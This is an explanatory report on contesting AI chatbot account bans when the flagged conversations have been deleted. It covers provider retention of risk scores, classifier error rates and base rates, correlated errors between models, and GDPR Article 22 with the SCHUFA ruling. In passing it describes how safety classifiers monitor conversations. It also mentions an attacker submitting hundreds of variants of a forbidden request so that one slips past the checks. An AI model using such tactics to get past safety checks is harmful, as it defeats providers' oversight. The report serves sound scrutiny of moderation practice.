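# Contesting an AI account ban when the conversations behind the risk score have been deleted

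## How an AI account comes to be banned and what is kept afterwards

AI companies enforce the rules for using their chatbots partly by banning accounts, which means suspending or terminating a user's access. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all reserve the power to do this. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, about 11.4 million accounts lost access to its services in the first half of 2026. That figure covers every ground for a ban, including use from an unsupported country.

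Many bans begin with an automated judgement about what the user typed. The company may keep the resulting risk score and the name of the rule involved for years, but delete the conversation much sooner. If the user contests the ban late, or contests a new ban that builds on an old one, the conversation that was scored may no longer exist. How likely this is depends on how the company decided on the ban and which records it deletes first.

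### From a conversation to a ban

Suppose a novelist spends several weeks using a chatbot to plan the plot and characters of a thriller about a poisoner. In one conversation, she asks how fast a certain toxin acts and whether a post-mortem would detect it. Her prompts and the chatbot's replies in that conversation are the "underlying conversation", the text from which the provider's systems compute a risk score.

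A classifier, an automated system that is often itself a language model, judges whether a conversation breaks a rule. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that its staff have prompted or further trained for the task. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that several can run at once during a chat, each checking for one kind of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists a wider mix of tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a database of known fingerprints, so a match ties the upload to a particular known file. A classifier has to estimate what a passage means, and it could misjudge one like the novelist's question about toxins.

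The classifier assigns a risk score, which is a number or category, to a conversation or an account. The companies disclose little about these scores. In its retention notice, Anthropic refers to "trust and safety classification scores" but does not explain whether a score is a probability, a grade of severity or the name of a policy.

When a score passes a threshold, the system flags the conversation. The company sets the threshold and can change it. According to *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic can make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and relax them again after a quiet period. The same question about toxins might therefore go unnoticed on a new account but be flagged on an account with a history of violations. Anthropic also acknowledges in the document that its safety features produce false positives and false negatives.

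A flag does not always lead to a ban. Anthropic may add instructions that steer Claude's next reply, stop Claude from replying, warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account. OpenAI treats a warning as a chance for the user to change course, but its *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* says further violations can lead to permanent deactivation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones when deciding on a penalty. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account as well as the AI products. At all three companies, a user's past conduct can affect later decisions, so a record of it can matter long after the conversation itself.

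Some bans are based on a pattern across several conversations rather than on any single one. OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of such a pattern. To find these patterns in computer use and possible cyberattacks, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* illustrates the need for this with the example of an attacker who may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request in the hope that one succeeds. Someone reviewing a ban of this kind would need many transcripts, or at least the summaries, and Anthropic's retention notice gives no retention period for summaries.

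It is hard to establish whether a person looks at the flagged material before a ban. In its April 2026 statement on community safety, OpenAI wrote that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. On its moderation page, which it updated six days later, OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content". Anthropic says it uses both automated systems and human review but does not specify which bans a person sees. The novelist could not tell from these statements whether a person had read her plot outline before she lost her account.

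In one case from June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it. The company did not alert the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising repeat violators had missed, and promised to strengthen that system and periodically reassess the thresholds for detecting violence. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) cites a lawsuit on behalf of an injured child that gives the label on the original flag as "gun violence activity and planning".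 The case shows why a company would want a lasting record of whom it has banned and why, and the label suggests how short such a record can be.

After a ban, OpenAI "may" notify the user with details and reasons, while Google sends a notification in the product, by email or both. The user can then make an internal appeal, asking the provider to review its own ban. A banned Claude user does this by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form, according to Anthropic's help page about warnings and appeals. OpenAI asks users to follow the link in the notice and supply any relevant context about their usage. None of the three companies promises in these descriptions to show the user the passage that caused the flag, so the novelist may have to supply context for a conversation she cannot identify.

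### What the companies keep, and for how long

A retention period is the longest time a provider says it keeps a given kind of data. The table gives the periods for personal accounts, taken from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Europe privacy policy*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Kind of data | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini Apps |
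|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | User can delete at any time | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats the user deletes | Gone from company systems within 30 days | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and de-identified text | User can delete at any time, but chats seen by human reviewers stay for up to 3 years |
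| Flagged text | Up to 2 years | May be kept after a ban; no period given | No separate period given |
| Classifier scores | Up to 7 years if the chat was flagged | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

If Anthropic's systems flagged the novelist's conversation in January 2026, the company could keep the text until January 2028 and the score until January 2033. For about five years, it would have the score without the conversation behind it. These dates are approximate because both retention periods are maximums and Anthropic does not say when they start. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same two periods for business customers.

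Under a 2024 version of Anthropic's notice *How long do you store personal data?*, the company kept classification scores for seven years "for all products", without requiring that a classifier had flagged the chat. The current version specifies seven years for scores from flagged chats and gives no period for other scores.

The consumer notice does not directly address what happens when a user deletes a chat that a classifier has already flagged. Under the version for organisations, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless they are flagged as a violation. The most likely reading is that a flag overrides deletion generally, so the chat would disappear from the user's history at once but Anthropic would keep its copy for up to two years.

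Anthropic also reserves the right "in all cases" to keep chats for longer where the law requires it, to resolve disputes, or as necessary to combat violations of its rules. This could help a banned user, since the company could keep the text during an appeal, but the provision does not oblige it to do so because a user objects. A court can order a provider to keep chats, as a US court did in 2025 when it required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased.

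According to OpenAI's published rules, neither a user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a chat once the user deletes it. If OpenAI bans specific content or an account, its European policy allows it to keep "that data" to protect its services from fraud, abuse and other violations. The policy does not specify how long, but lists factors that OpenAI considers, such as the purpose of the processing, the sensitivity of the information and the risk from unauthorised disclosure. It does not include classifier scores among the kinds of personal data it describes. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI erases the flagged text before the score, after it or at the same time.

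Google is similarly unclear about what it keeps. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, both to improve the service and to deal with violations of Google's terms, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity. It disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so a chat might survive with nothing linking it to the person who wrote it. Google does not say whether it keeps a second, linked copy when the review concerns a possible violation. It also keeps some data longer for purposes such as security and preventing fraud and abuse, but does not say how long.

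Unlike its competitors, Anthropic has published how long it keeps scores, so the five-year gap is documented only for Anthropic. This does not show that its practice is worse than theirs.

Some traces of a ban may outlast all these periods. A person whose Claude account Anthropic disabled for breaking its usage policy cannot open another with the same email address, "regardless of waiting period", according to Anthropic's *Creating a new account after deletion* (2026). OpenAI removes a phone number from its system 30 days after a user permanently deletes an account, but only if it had not disabled the account for a violation, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. To do any of this, a company needs a record of who the user was and that a ban took place, but it does not need the conversation.

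Some business customers may have access to the text of their conversations when the provider does not. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a monitoring system, previewed in August 2026, for customers whose prompts OpenAI has agreed not to retain. Automated tools look for patterns across a customer's traffic and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI would be enforcing its rules without the text, much as a provider does when only a score is left, but a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant passages. People with personal accounts have no assurance that they will have the text to share.

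### Four situations after a ban

A user who contests a ban can be in any of four situations, which call for different remedies. There are no public figures on how often each occurs. Anthropic, for example, reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026, but does not break these down by whether the flagged conversation still existed when a reviewer considered the appeal.

Soon after a ban, the provider probably still has the flagged text but does not show it to the user. This is likely the usual situation, since most people who object to a ban presumably do so within days or weeks, well within Anthropic's two-year retention period. The company's reviewer can then reread the conversation, while the user has to guess which one it was. The novelist might still have every chat in her own history and not know that one question about toxins, among several hundred, led to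 the ban. Banned Claude users can log in and export their data, which would help her search, but Anthropic may restrict what the export contains depending on the violation. When the text still exists, the remedy is for the provider to disclose it to the user.

A user is in a worse position when the flagged text survives but the chats that explained it do not. The novelist may have tidied her history in the spring and deleted the conversations in which she laid out her plot. No classifier had flagged them, so they were removed from Anthropic's systems within 30 days. With a different product she might never have had a lasting copy, because OpenAI keeps temporary chats for no more than 30 days as a rule, and Google keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours if the user has turned off the setting that saves activity. A reviewer would then see her questions about an undetectable poison without any sign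 that they were for a novel. OpenAI justifies human review on the grounds that automated systems can miss intent, but a reviewer has to infer intent from the surrounding material. Because flagged text is kept longer, the remaining record will tend to contain the passages a classifier flagged without the ones that showed they were innocent.

The problem arises when only the score survives. Suppose the novelist received a warning in 2026, did not contest it, and was banned in 2030 after a second flag. If the company counts the earlier violation against her, half of the case is a four-year-old score for text that Anthropic would ordinarily have deleted by 2028. She cannot rebut the score, and the company's own staff cannot check it. Someone refused a new account because of an old ban faces the same difficulty. How much weight providers give to old scores is unknown. OpenAI confirms that past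 violations count but does not say how far back it looks, and Anthropic does not explain what it does with a score in its sixth or seventh year. Still, a company that keeps scores for seven years presumably expects to use them.

Finally, the user may have deleted the material, often months before any ban, to tidy up or for privacy. Users can also delete it after a ban, because Anthropic lets all banned users delete their accounts and presents that option on the same screen as the appeal form and the export. An embarrassed or angry user could easily choose deletion first, which would probably be a serious mistake. The unflagged chats, which may hold the only evidence of an innocent purpose, would disappear within 30 days, while Anthropic could keep the flagged text for up to two years and the score for up to seven. Since the appeal form works only for someone logged in to the banned account,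 deleting the account may also prevent an appeal. A user who thinks a ban was wrong should save the ban notice and export everything available before deleting anything.

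## What a risk score can prove without the conversation

A transcript would show what the novelist typed, while a risk score is a classifier's inference from that text. The score does record that a particular system processed something from her account on a particular date and produced that result. But a reviewer who has only the figure 0.93 and the label "poisons" cannot reconstruct her question about toxins, because many other conversations could have produced the same score and label. A longer label, such as "gun violence activity and planning" in the Tumbler Ridge case, reads more like a description of what someone did, but it is still a conclusion about the text.

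A written explanation from the classifier would not replace the deleted conversations either. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. A model's stated reason may therefore be a poor guide to why it flagged something.

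### How often a flag is right

A score can still support a claim about probability, but only alongside facts about the classifier, such as the company's threshold for a flag and the classifier's false positive rate, precision and calibration. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that broke the rule. If a classifier is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the conversations it scores at 0.9 are violations.

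A banned user needs to know the precision, which can be low even when the false positive rate is tiny. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1 in 1,000 breaks a certain rule. Its classifier detects 95% of the 10,000 violators, which gives 9,500 correct flags. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,990,000 accounts, which gives 9,990 wrong ones. A flag is then right about 49% of the time. The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common violations are to begin with:

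| Accounts that break the rule | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but a flag for spam might deserve much more trust than a flag for planning a poisoning, simply because spam is more common.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same result for content that makes up 0.1% of a platform, and adds that the false positives in its setting were mostly borderline material and rarely benign. The novelist's question is also borderline when read alone, so flagging it might look reasonable, but banning her for it would still be a mistake.

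The calculation concerns flags, and some flags never lead to a ban. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, states that the violations that can lead to termination are "typically a result of manual review". If reviewers catch many of the false positives, a smaller share of bans than of flags will be wrong. But nobody can check whether the reviewer judged a conversation correctly once its text has been deleted.

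It also matters whether a published error rate applies to accounts or to messages. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages, and its errors are random, a user who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

A provider can reduce wrong flags by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more violations. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts from specialised fields and found that two open models, when held to a false positive rate of 1%, caught only 43.5% and 46% of the harmful prompts. Anthropic makes detection more sensitive for repeat violators, which lowers the threshold. Each new flag on such an account is weaker evidence on its own, although the user's history may make a violation more likely. If the earlier violation was a false positive, the account is now more likely to be wrongly flagged again.

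A score's calibration also depends on how common violations are in the data. Developers often test classifiers on sets in which about half the items are harmful. On such a set, a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the item is harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 real conversations is a violation, the same score from the same classifier would mean a less than 1% chance. A reviewer who reads an old 0.9 as "90% likely" could overestimate the probability by a factor of about a hundred.

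### Why five flags are not five proofs

In the example, the classifier flags 95% of violators and 0.1% of innocent users, so it is 950 times as likely to flag a violator. One flag raises the odds of a violation from 1:999 to about even. If a second flag were independent of the first, it would multiply the odds by 950 again, to about 900:1, and five independent flags would leave no realistic doubt.

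But suppose the novelist asks about the same toxin while planning five different chapters. If the classifier misread her first question because it didn't take the plot into account, it will probably misread the other four for the same reason. If it repeats its mistake 90% of the time, and flags a real violator's further messages 95% of the time, each further flag multiplies the odds that she broke the rule by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The four further flags raise the chance that she broke the rule from 49% to 54%.

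The 90% is an assumption, but several studies have found that AI models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Kohli used a standard formula in which *k* votes with an average error correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

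Kohli's models were different systems processing the same text, while the novelist's flags come from one system processing similar texts. There is little reason to expect her flags to overlap less. With a correlation of 0.9, five flags count as about 1.1 independent flags under the formula.

A second classifier may not add much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, which is a concern for a company like Anthropic whose classifiers are all versions of one model. Using another company's model may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. People seem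 to be more varied. On Kohli's measure, the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. A person who reads the text afresh is therefore likely to add more than another automated flag, if the text still exists.

### What studies have measured

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows how much precision can vary. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky in four groups of 1,000. Two of them independently judged every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. They then gave the same rules to several AI models and compared the results.

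When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 checked randomly chosen posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe, only 31% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. When it checked posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% of which were unsafe, 87% of the posts it flagged were unsafe. It flagged none of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and charities.

The published figures also imply that GPT-5.6 flagged between 3% and 4% of the safe posts in the random group, but about three-quarters of the safe posts in the group that Bluesky had moderated. A classifier's false positive rate therefore depends on the text it is given. The rate can be low for ordinary text and very high for harmless text that resembles a violation, such as the novelist's. The result also suggests that a new classifier will often repeat an old one's mistakes, since GPT-5.6 also flagged most of the posts that Bluesky had wrongly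 labelled.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven existing test sets into about 1,400 items, half harmful and half benign, with some benign prompts that merely sound dangerous. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the benign items, including someone's description of coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrongly flagged only 6%, but missed a quarter of the harmful items. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. On benign items, Llama's confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 73 percentage points, so a high score was weak evidence that the model was right. Most of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of how widely classifiers differ than of how well any provider's current system performs.

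Other measurements fall between these extremes:

- *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, wrongly flagged about 0.06% of plain questions on mathematics, coding and general topics.
- In *PGuard* (2026), versions of a new safety filter intercepted between 3.7% and 5.1% of benign text queries from real traffic.
- *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku label 1.25 million comments on news articles. The model flagged 18.8% of the comments that human raters had judged non-toxic.

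At a false positive rate of 4%, the provider in the worked example would wrongly flag about 400,000 accounts, and only about 2% of its flags would be correct. Providers presumably demand much stronger evidence for banning an account than for blocking a message, but outsiders cannot check this. In OpenAI's report for 2024, the section on accuracy and the possible rate of error gives no error rate. It describes a new moderation model that scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, ChatGPT uses an internal version of the company's public moderation tool, so independent tests of the public tool are only a rough guide to how the company polices accounts.

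### Which errors a user could still show

A ban can be wrong for reasons unrelated to how the classifier scored the text, and some of these leave evidence outside the deleted conversations. The most useful evidence of this kind is metadata, meaning records of how an account was used, such as login times and devices, rather than what was written.

| Possible error | From the score alone | From metadata | From the text |
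|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or stolen account | No | Often | Sometimes, if the writing is clearly someone else's |
| Misread text | No | No | Yes |
| Missing context | No | Rarely | Yes, but may need other chats too |
| Misapplied rule | No | Only if the wrong version of the rule was in use | Yes |
| Faulty aggregation | Sometimes, if the user gets every score | Usually | Needed if flags may concern the same passage |
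| Software fault | Rarely | Often, with data from other accounts | Sometimes |

A user whose account was stolen has the best prospects. Minfin's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on sudden deactivations, lists signs of suspicious activity that OpenAI highlights: logins from unusual places or unknown devices, odd changes in how the account behaves, and many simultaneous sessions. A provider could check whether most of these occurred around the time of the flag without seeing the conversation. They are not conclusive, because a VPN hides a user's location and can make the user's own logins appear to come from unusual places.

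By contrast, an error caused by misreading the text can't be detected without the conversation. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to "kill" a computer process, and *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a detector that treated a question about repairing a cracked pipe as an attack. Anyone who read those requests would see the error within seconds. In the second study, the false positives' scores were so close together that no change of threshold would have fixed the problem, so the scores could not be used to identify the mistaken flags.

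Without context, a researcher's sample of extremist material or a quotation from an abusive message may also look like genuine extremism or abuse. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenge hate speech. In Chance and Chang's test, no system reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned. The novelist could send a reviewer her manuscript or a publishing contract to show that she was writing a thriller about a poisoner, but neither would show that the flagged conversation was part of the work.

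A classifier may also understand a passage but apply the wrong standard to it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes relied on broad ideas of what is unsafe instead of the criterion in their instructions. Some blocked requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures, even though the criterion allowed such mentions. A policy label identifies the rule the company meant to apply, but the user needs the text of her conversation to argue that the rule did not cover it.

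A list of old scores would help most in detecting faulty aggregation. At OpenAI, an automated system keeps count of each account's violations. If such a system counted one prompt three times because the user pressed "retry", three identical scores within a minute would suggest the error. A dated list could also show that the system had counted a violation the company later withdrew. Neither mistake would be visible in a single total, such as "four violations".

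Software faults are hard for one person to detect but may be obvious across thousands of accounts. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* describes how the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts in 2026. Its system for detecting known harmful images had mistakenly matched harmless square grids, including chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. A separate bug then imposed a ban instead of a temporary pause on uploads. Logs could have exposed the ban bug, but people had to see the images to recognise the matching error. In June 2026, OpenAI restored access to users it had incorrectly suspended, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). Someone banned during a known incident like these could make a good case with little more than the date of the ban.

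### Why a company may be unable to reproduce a score

A company that has deleted a conversation can't test a disputed score by running the classifier on it again. That test would probably work with the original text and system. Hu repeated some tests with three different random seeds, and the error rates barely changed because the models always gave their most probable answer. But even if the user has her own copy of the conversation, the system may have changed in three ways.

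The classifier that produced the score may also be gone. OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, and Chance and Chang note that Google is retiring Perspective API, which many platforms have used to score comments. Outsiders may not know which version they are dealing with, because several of the companies that Hartmann and colleagues studied disclosed no model version or date.

The threshold may have moved, so the same score could lead to a different result. Chance and Chang point out that OpenAI's public moderation tool shows its scores but not the score at which the company acts. A user who learns that her score was 0.71 cannot tell whether it was far above the threshold, barely above it or, because of an error, below it.

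The policy may also have changed, which in effect replaces any classifier that works from written instructions. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models more detailed rules, the share of posts flagged fell by roughly half, though about 95% of individual decisions stayed the same. Most posts are harmless under any wording, so the changes fall on the few borderline ones. Trivial changes can matter too. In Hu's tests, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the direction of a model's errors in 4 of 12 cases, while rewording the policy did so in only 1.

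Version records would fix part of this. If the company stored each score with the model version, instructions, threshold and policy in force at the time, a reviewer could confirm that the score passed the threshold and that the rule already existed. The reviewer could also check whether the same version had caused a known batch of errors. If the company had also kept the old model, it could measure the model's precision on new test cases or run it on the user's copy of the chat. But without the conversation, the novelist could not show that the classifier misread her, even if a complete version record established that it worked as designed on the day it scored her.

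### Whether a good score is better than a hurried reader

A provider might reply that people also make mistakes. A moderator with a long queue may review a conversation less thoroughly than a classifier does, and may judge similar cases differently at different times of day. Majumdar and colleagues' results on random posts offer some support for this view. Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of violations found, while Bluesky's deployed mix of automated tools and human moderators scored 0.22.

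F1, however, rises when a system catches more violators, which doesn't help someone who was wrongly banned. Bluesky's system missed most of the unsafe posts, but every post it flagged in the random group was unsafe, compared with 55% of those Gemini flagged. Bluesky flagged only a handful of posts in that group, so its perfect record is weak evidence, but the comparison shows that a model can be better overall and still be wrong more often when it flags a post.

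The objection also depends on what "well-validated" means. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major studies of US pretrial risk scores usually report how well a tool ranks people, but rarely its precision at the threshold in use. For an account ban, a useful validation would report precision for the version and threshold used in the ban, on the same kind of text. It would also need reliable labels to compare against. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that a meaningful share of its model's apparent errors on five test sets came from ambiguous or contestable human labels. Researchers judge a classifier's accuracy against such labels, so a validation study in effect measures how closely the classifier agrees with people who could read the text. By contrast, breath-test machines, whose readings US courts have accepted without the original sample, measure a physical quantity.

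Scores are probably most useful for deciding which conversations a person should read. When Hu set aside the half of the items that Google's Gemma 2 was least confident about, the model's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. A provider can use a score this way only while it still has the conversations.

If a company could show that a classifier's flags were right 99% of the time for the kind of text at issue, a reviewer could reasonably give an old score a lot of weight, perhaps more than a moderator's one-line note. But if the company banned 100,000 people based on those flags, about 1,000 of them would be innocent, and nothing in their scores would distinguish them from the other 99,000.

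## When a ban is a solely automated decision under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also binds companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without real human involvement. If the novelist lives in the EU and her ban is such a decision, the provider needs a legal justification for automating it, and she can ask for a person to reconsider it. Article 22 does not apply if a member of staff actually made the decision, even if the decision was poor.

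The leading cases concern a credit score and the accounts of ride-hailing drivers, so applying them to AI accounts means arguing by analogy.

### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU treated this as a prohibition that a company can breach even if the person affected never objects, so the novelist would not have had to opt out of automated bans in advance.

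There are three exceptions, each with safeguards for the user:

| Exception | What the provider must show | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the user | At least human intervention, a chance for the user to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
| Authorising law | EU or national law permits the decision | Those in the authorising law, which must include at least the same three, according to the SCHUFA judgment |
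| Explicit consent | The user expressly agreed to decisions of this kind | The same three as for a contract |

A provider would most likely argue that the automated decision is necessary for its contract with the user, because the user accepted terms that forbid certain uses and the provider has to enforce them. But the same court interpreted similar wording in Article 6 of the GDPR strictly in a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data. It held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to a purpose integral to what the user was promised.

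The number of bans gives providers an argument for automation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If each ban took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 1,300 full-time reviewers on duty every day. The real number would be lower, since nobody has to read a conversation to establish that a user is in an unsupported country. But the company received only 398,000 appeals in the same period, or about 2,200 a day, which 46 people could review at the same pace. The volume of bans might therefore justify automating the first decision, but it is a poor reason to deny human review to people who ask for it.

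The contract exception also requires a contract between the provider and the person affected. If an employer bought the account, the provider may have no contract with the employee who used it, unless the employee separately accepted the provider's terms. Without such a contract, the exception might not cover a ban on that employee.

Explicit consent is an unlikely basis for bans. Accepting general terms of service is not the same as expressly agreeing to automated decisions, and a user can withdraw consent at any time, even when she expects a ban.

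A provider that claimed a law authorised its automated decision would have to identify that law. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions laws that allow automated decisions to monitor fraud or to ensure the security and reliability of a service, but a recital only guides interpretation and does not authorise decisions. Recital 71 also states that solely automated decisions should not concern children, which could matter for a service with teenage users.

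Even when an exception applies, Article 22(4) prohibits basing the decision on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sex life, unless the person explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. This limit could affect many bans, because people share a lot of such information with chatbots. A classifier that flags a user's description of harming herself is probably processing health data, and the contract exception alone would not permit an automated ban based on that data. The novelist's question about toxins reveals nothing about her own health, so the limit would probably not help her.

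### What the court decided in SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It calculates scores that predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan, by comparing that person with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

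SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

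Neither company seemed to fit Article 22. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but did not decide on the loan. Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee made the final decision, and that companies had generally assumed this kind of human step kept them outside Article 22.

The court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the GDPR's term for automated processing that evaluates a person. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

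On 7 December 2023, the court therefore held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. It left the German court to check whether a national law on credit scoring authorised the practice. The German court had serious doubts about that law because the law regulated how companies use scores but not how they create them.

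SCHUFA also objected that the case was pointless because it had already erased the disputed score. The court answered the question anyway because the German judges still needed to know which standard to apply when they reviewed the authority's decision. The court did not consider how the erasure might affect OQ's ability to prove a mistake.

More than five years passed between OQ's complaint and the judgment, and the case then returned to the German court. If a banned user's case took as long, flagged text that Anthropic keeps for two years could be deleted about three years before the judgment, unless the company preserved it for the dispute.

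### Whether SCHUFA applies when one company scores and decides

The judgment concerns a credit agency that sends a score to another company. An AI provider calculates the score and imposes the ban itself, so the ruling does not directly cover such bans.

Part of the court's reasoning also does not apply when the same company calculates the risk score and imposes the ban. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank would be unable to because it generally lacked the information. That gap does not arise with a single company, because the ban is clearly its own decision and it has whatever information still exists.

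A banned user could argue that the score is the decision, because the provider's staff act on it much as the bank did. It would be odd if a company could avoid Article 22 by doing its own scoring. But a court could reply that the company doesn't avoid Article 22, because the ban is also a decision and the article applies to it directly.

A simpler argument is that the ban itself is the relevant decision and the reviewer contributed too little for it to count as a human one. SCHUFA supports this only indirectly, because the court never ruled on whether the bank's own refusal was solely automated. But it does show that a company cannot rely merely on having an employee at the end of the process. Noguera expects the ruling to affect other sectors that rely heavily on automated decisions, including insurance, housing and employment.

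A user whose conversation no longer exists could combine these points into an argument with six steps:

1. Scoring a user's conversations is profiling.
2. Losing the account significantly affects the user.
3. A reviewer who sees only the score draws strongly on it.
4. The ban is therefore still a solely automated decision.
5. The user must therefore be able to contest it.
6. To contest it, she needs something to examine.

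The argument is strongest for a paid account that someone needs for work, if the reviewer saw only a score. It is weaker for a free account, and it fails if a competent reviewer read the full text before the ban.

### Profiling and the effect of losing an account

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests, reliability or behaviour. A provider could argue that its classifier evaluates text rather than the person who wrote it. This is plausible when one flag blocks one reply. It is less plausible when the provider attaches scores to an account, counts them over time and makes detection more sensitive because of them, since it is then assessing the user's behaviour.

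The user may not need to show that the ban involved profiling. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so a decision can fall under it without any profiling. A ban triggered by hash-matching might be an example. Whether the account is free or paid makes no difference to this step.

The effect of a ban is more open to dispute. One argument is that a ban has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. This argument would also cover free accounts, because their users accept terms of service too, and nobody would have to measure how much harm a ban caused.

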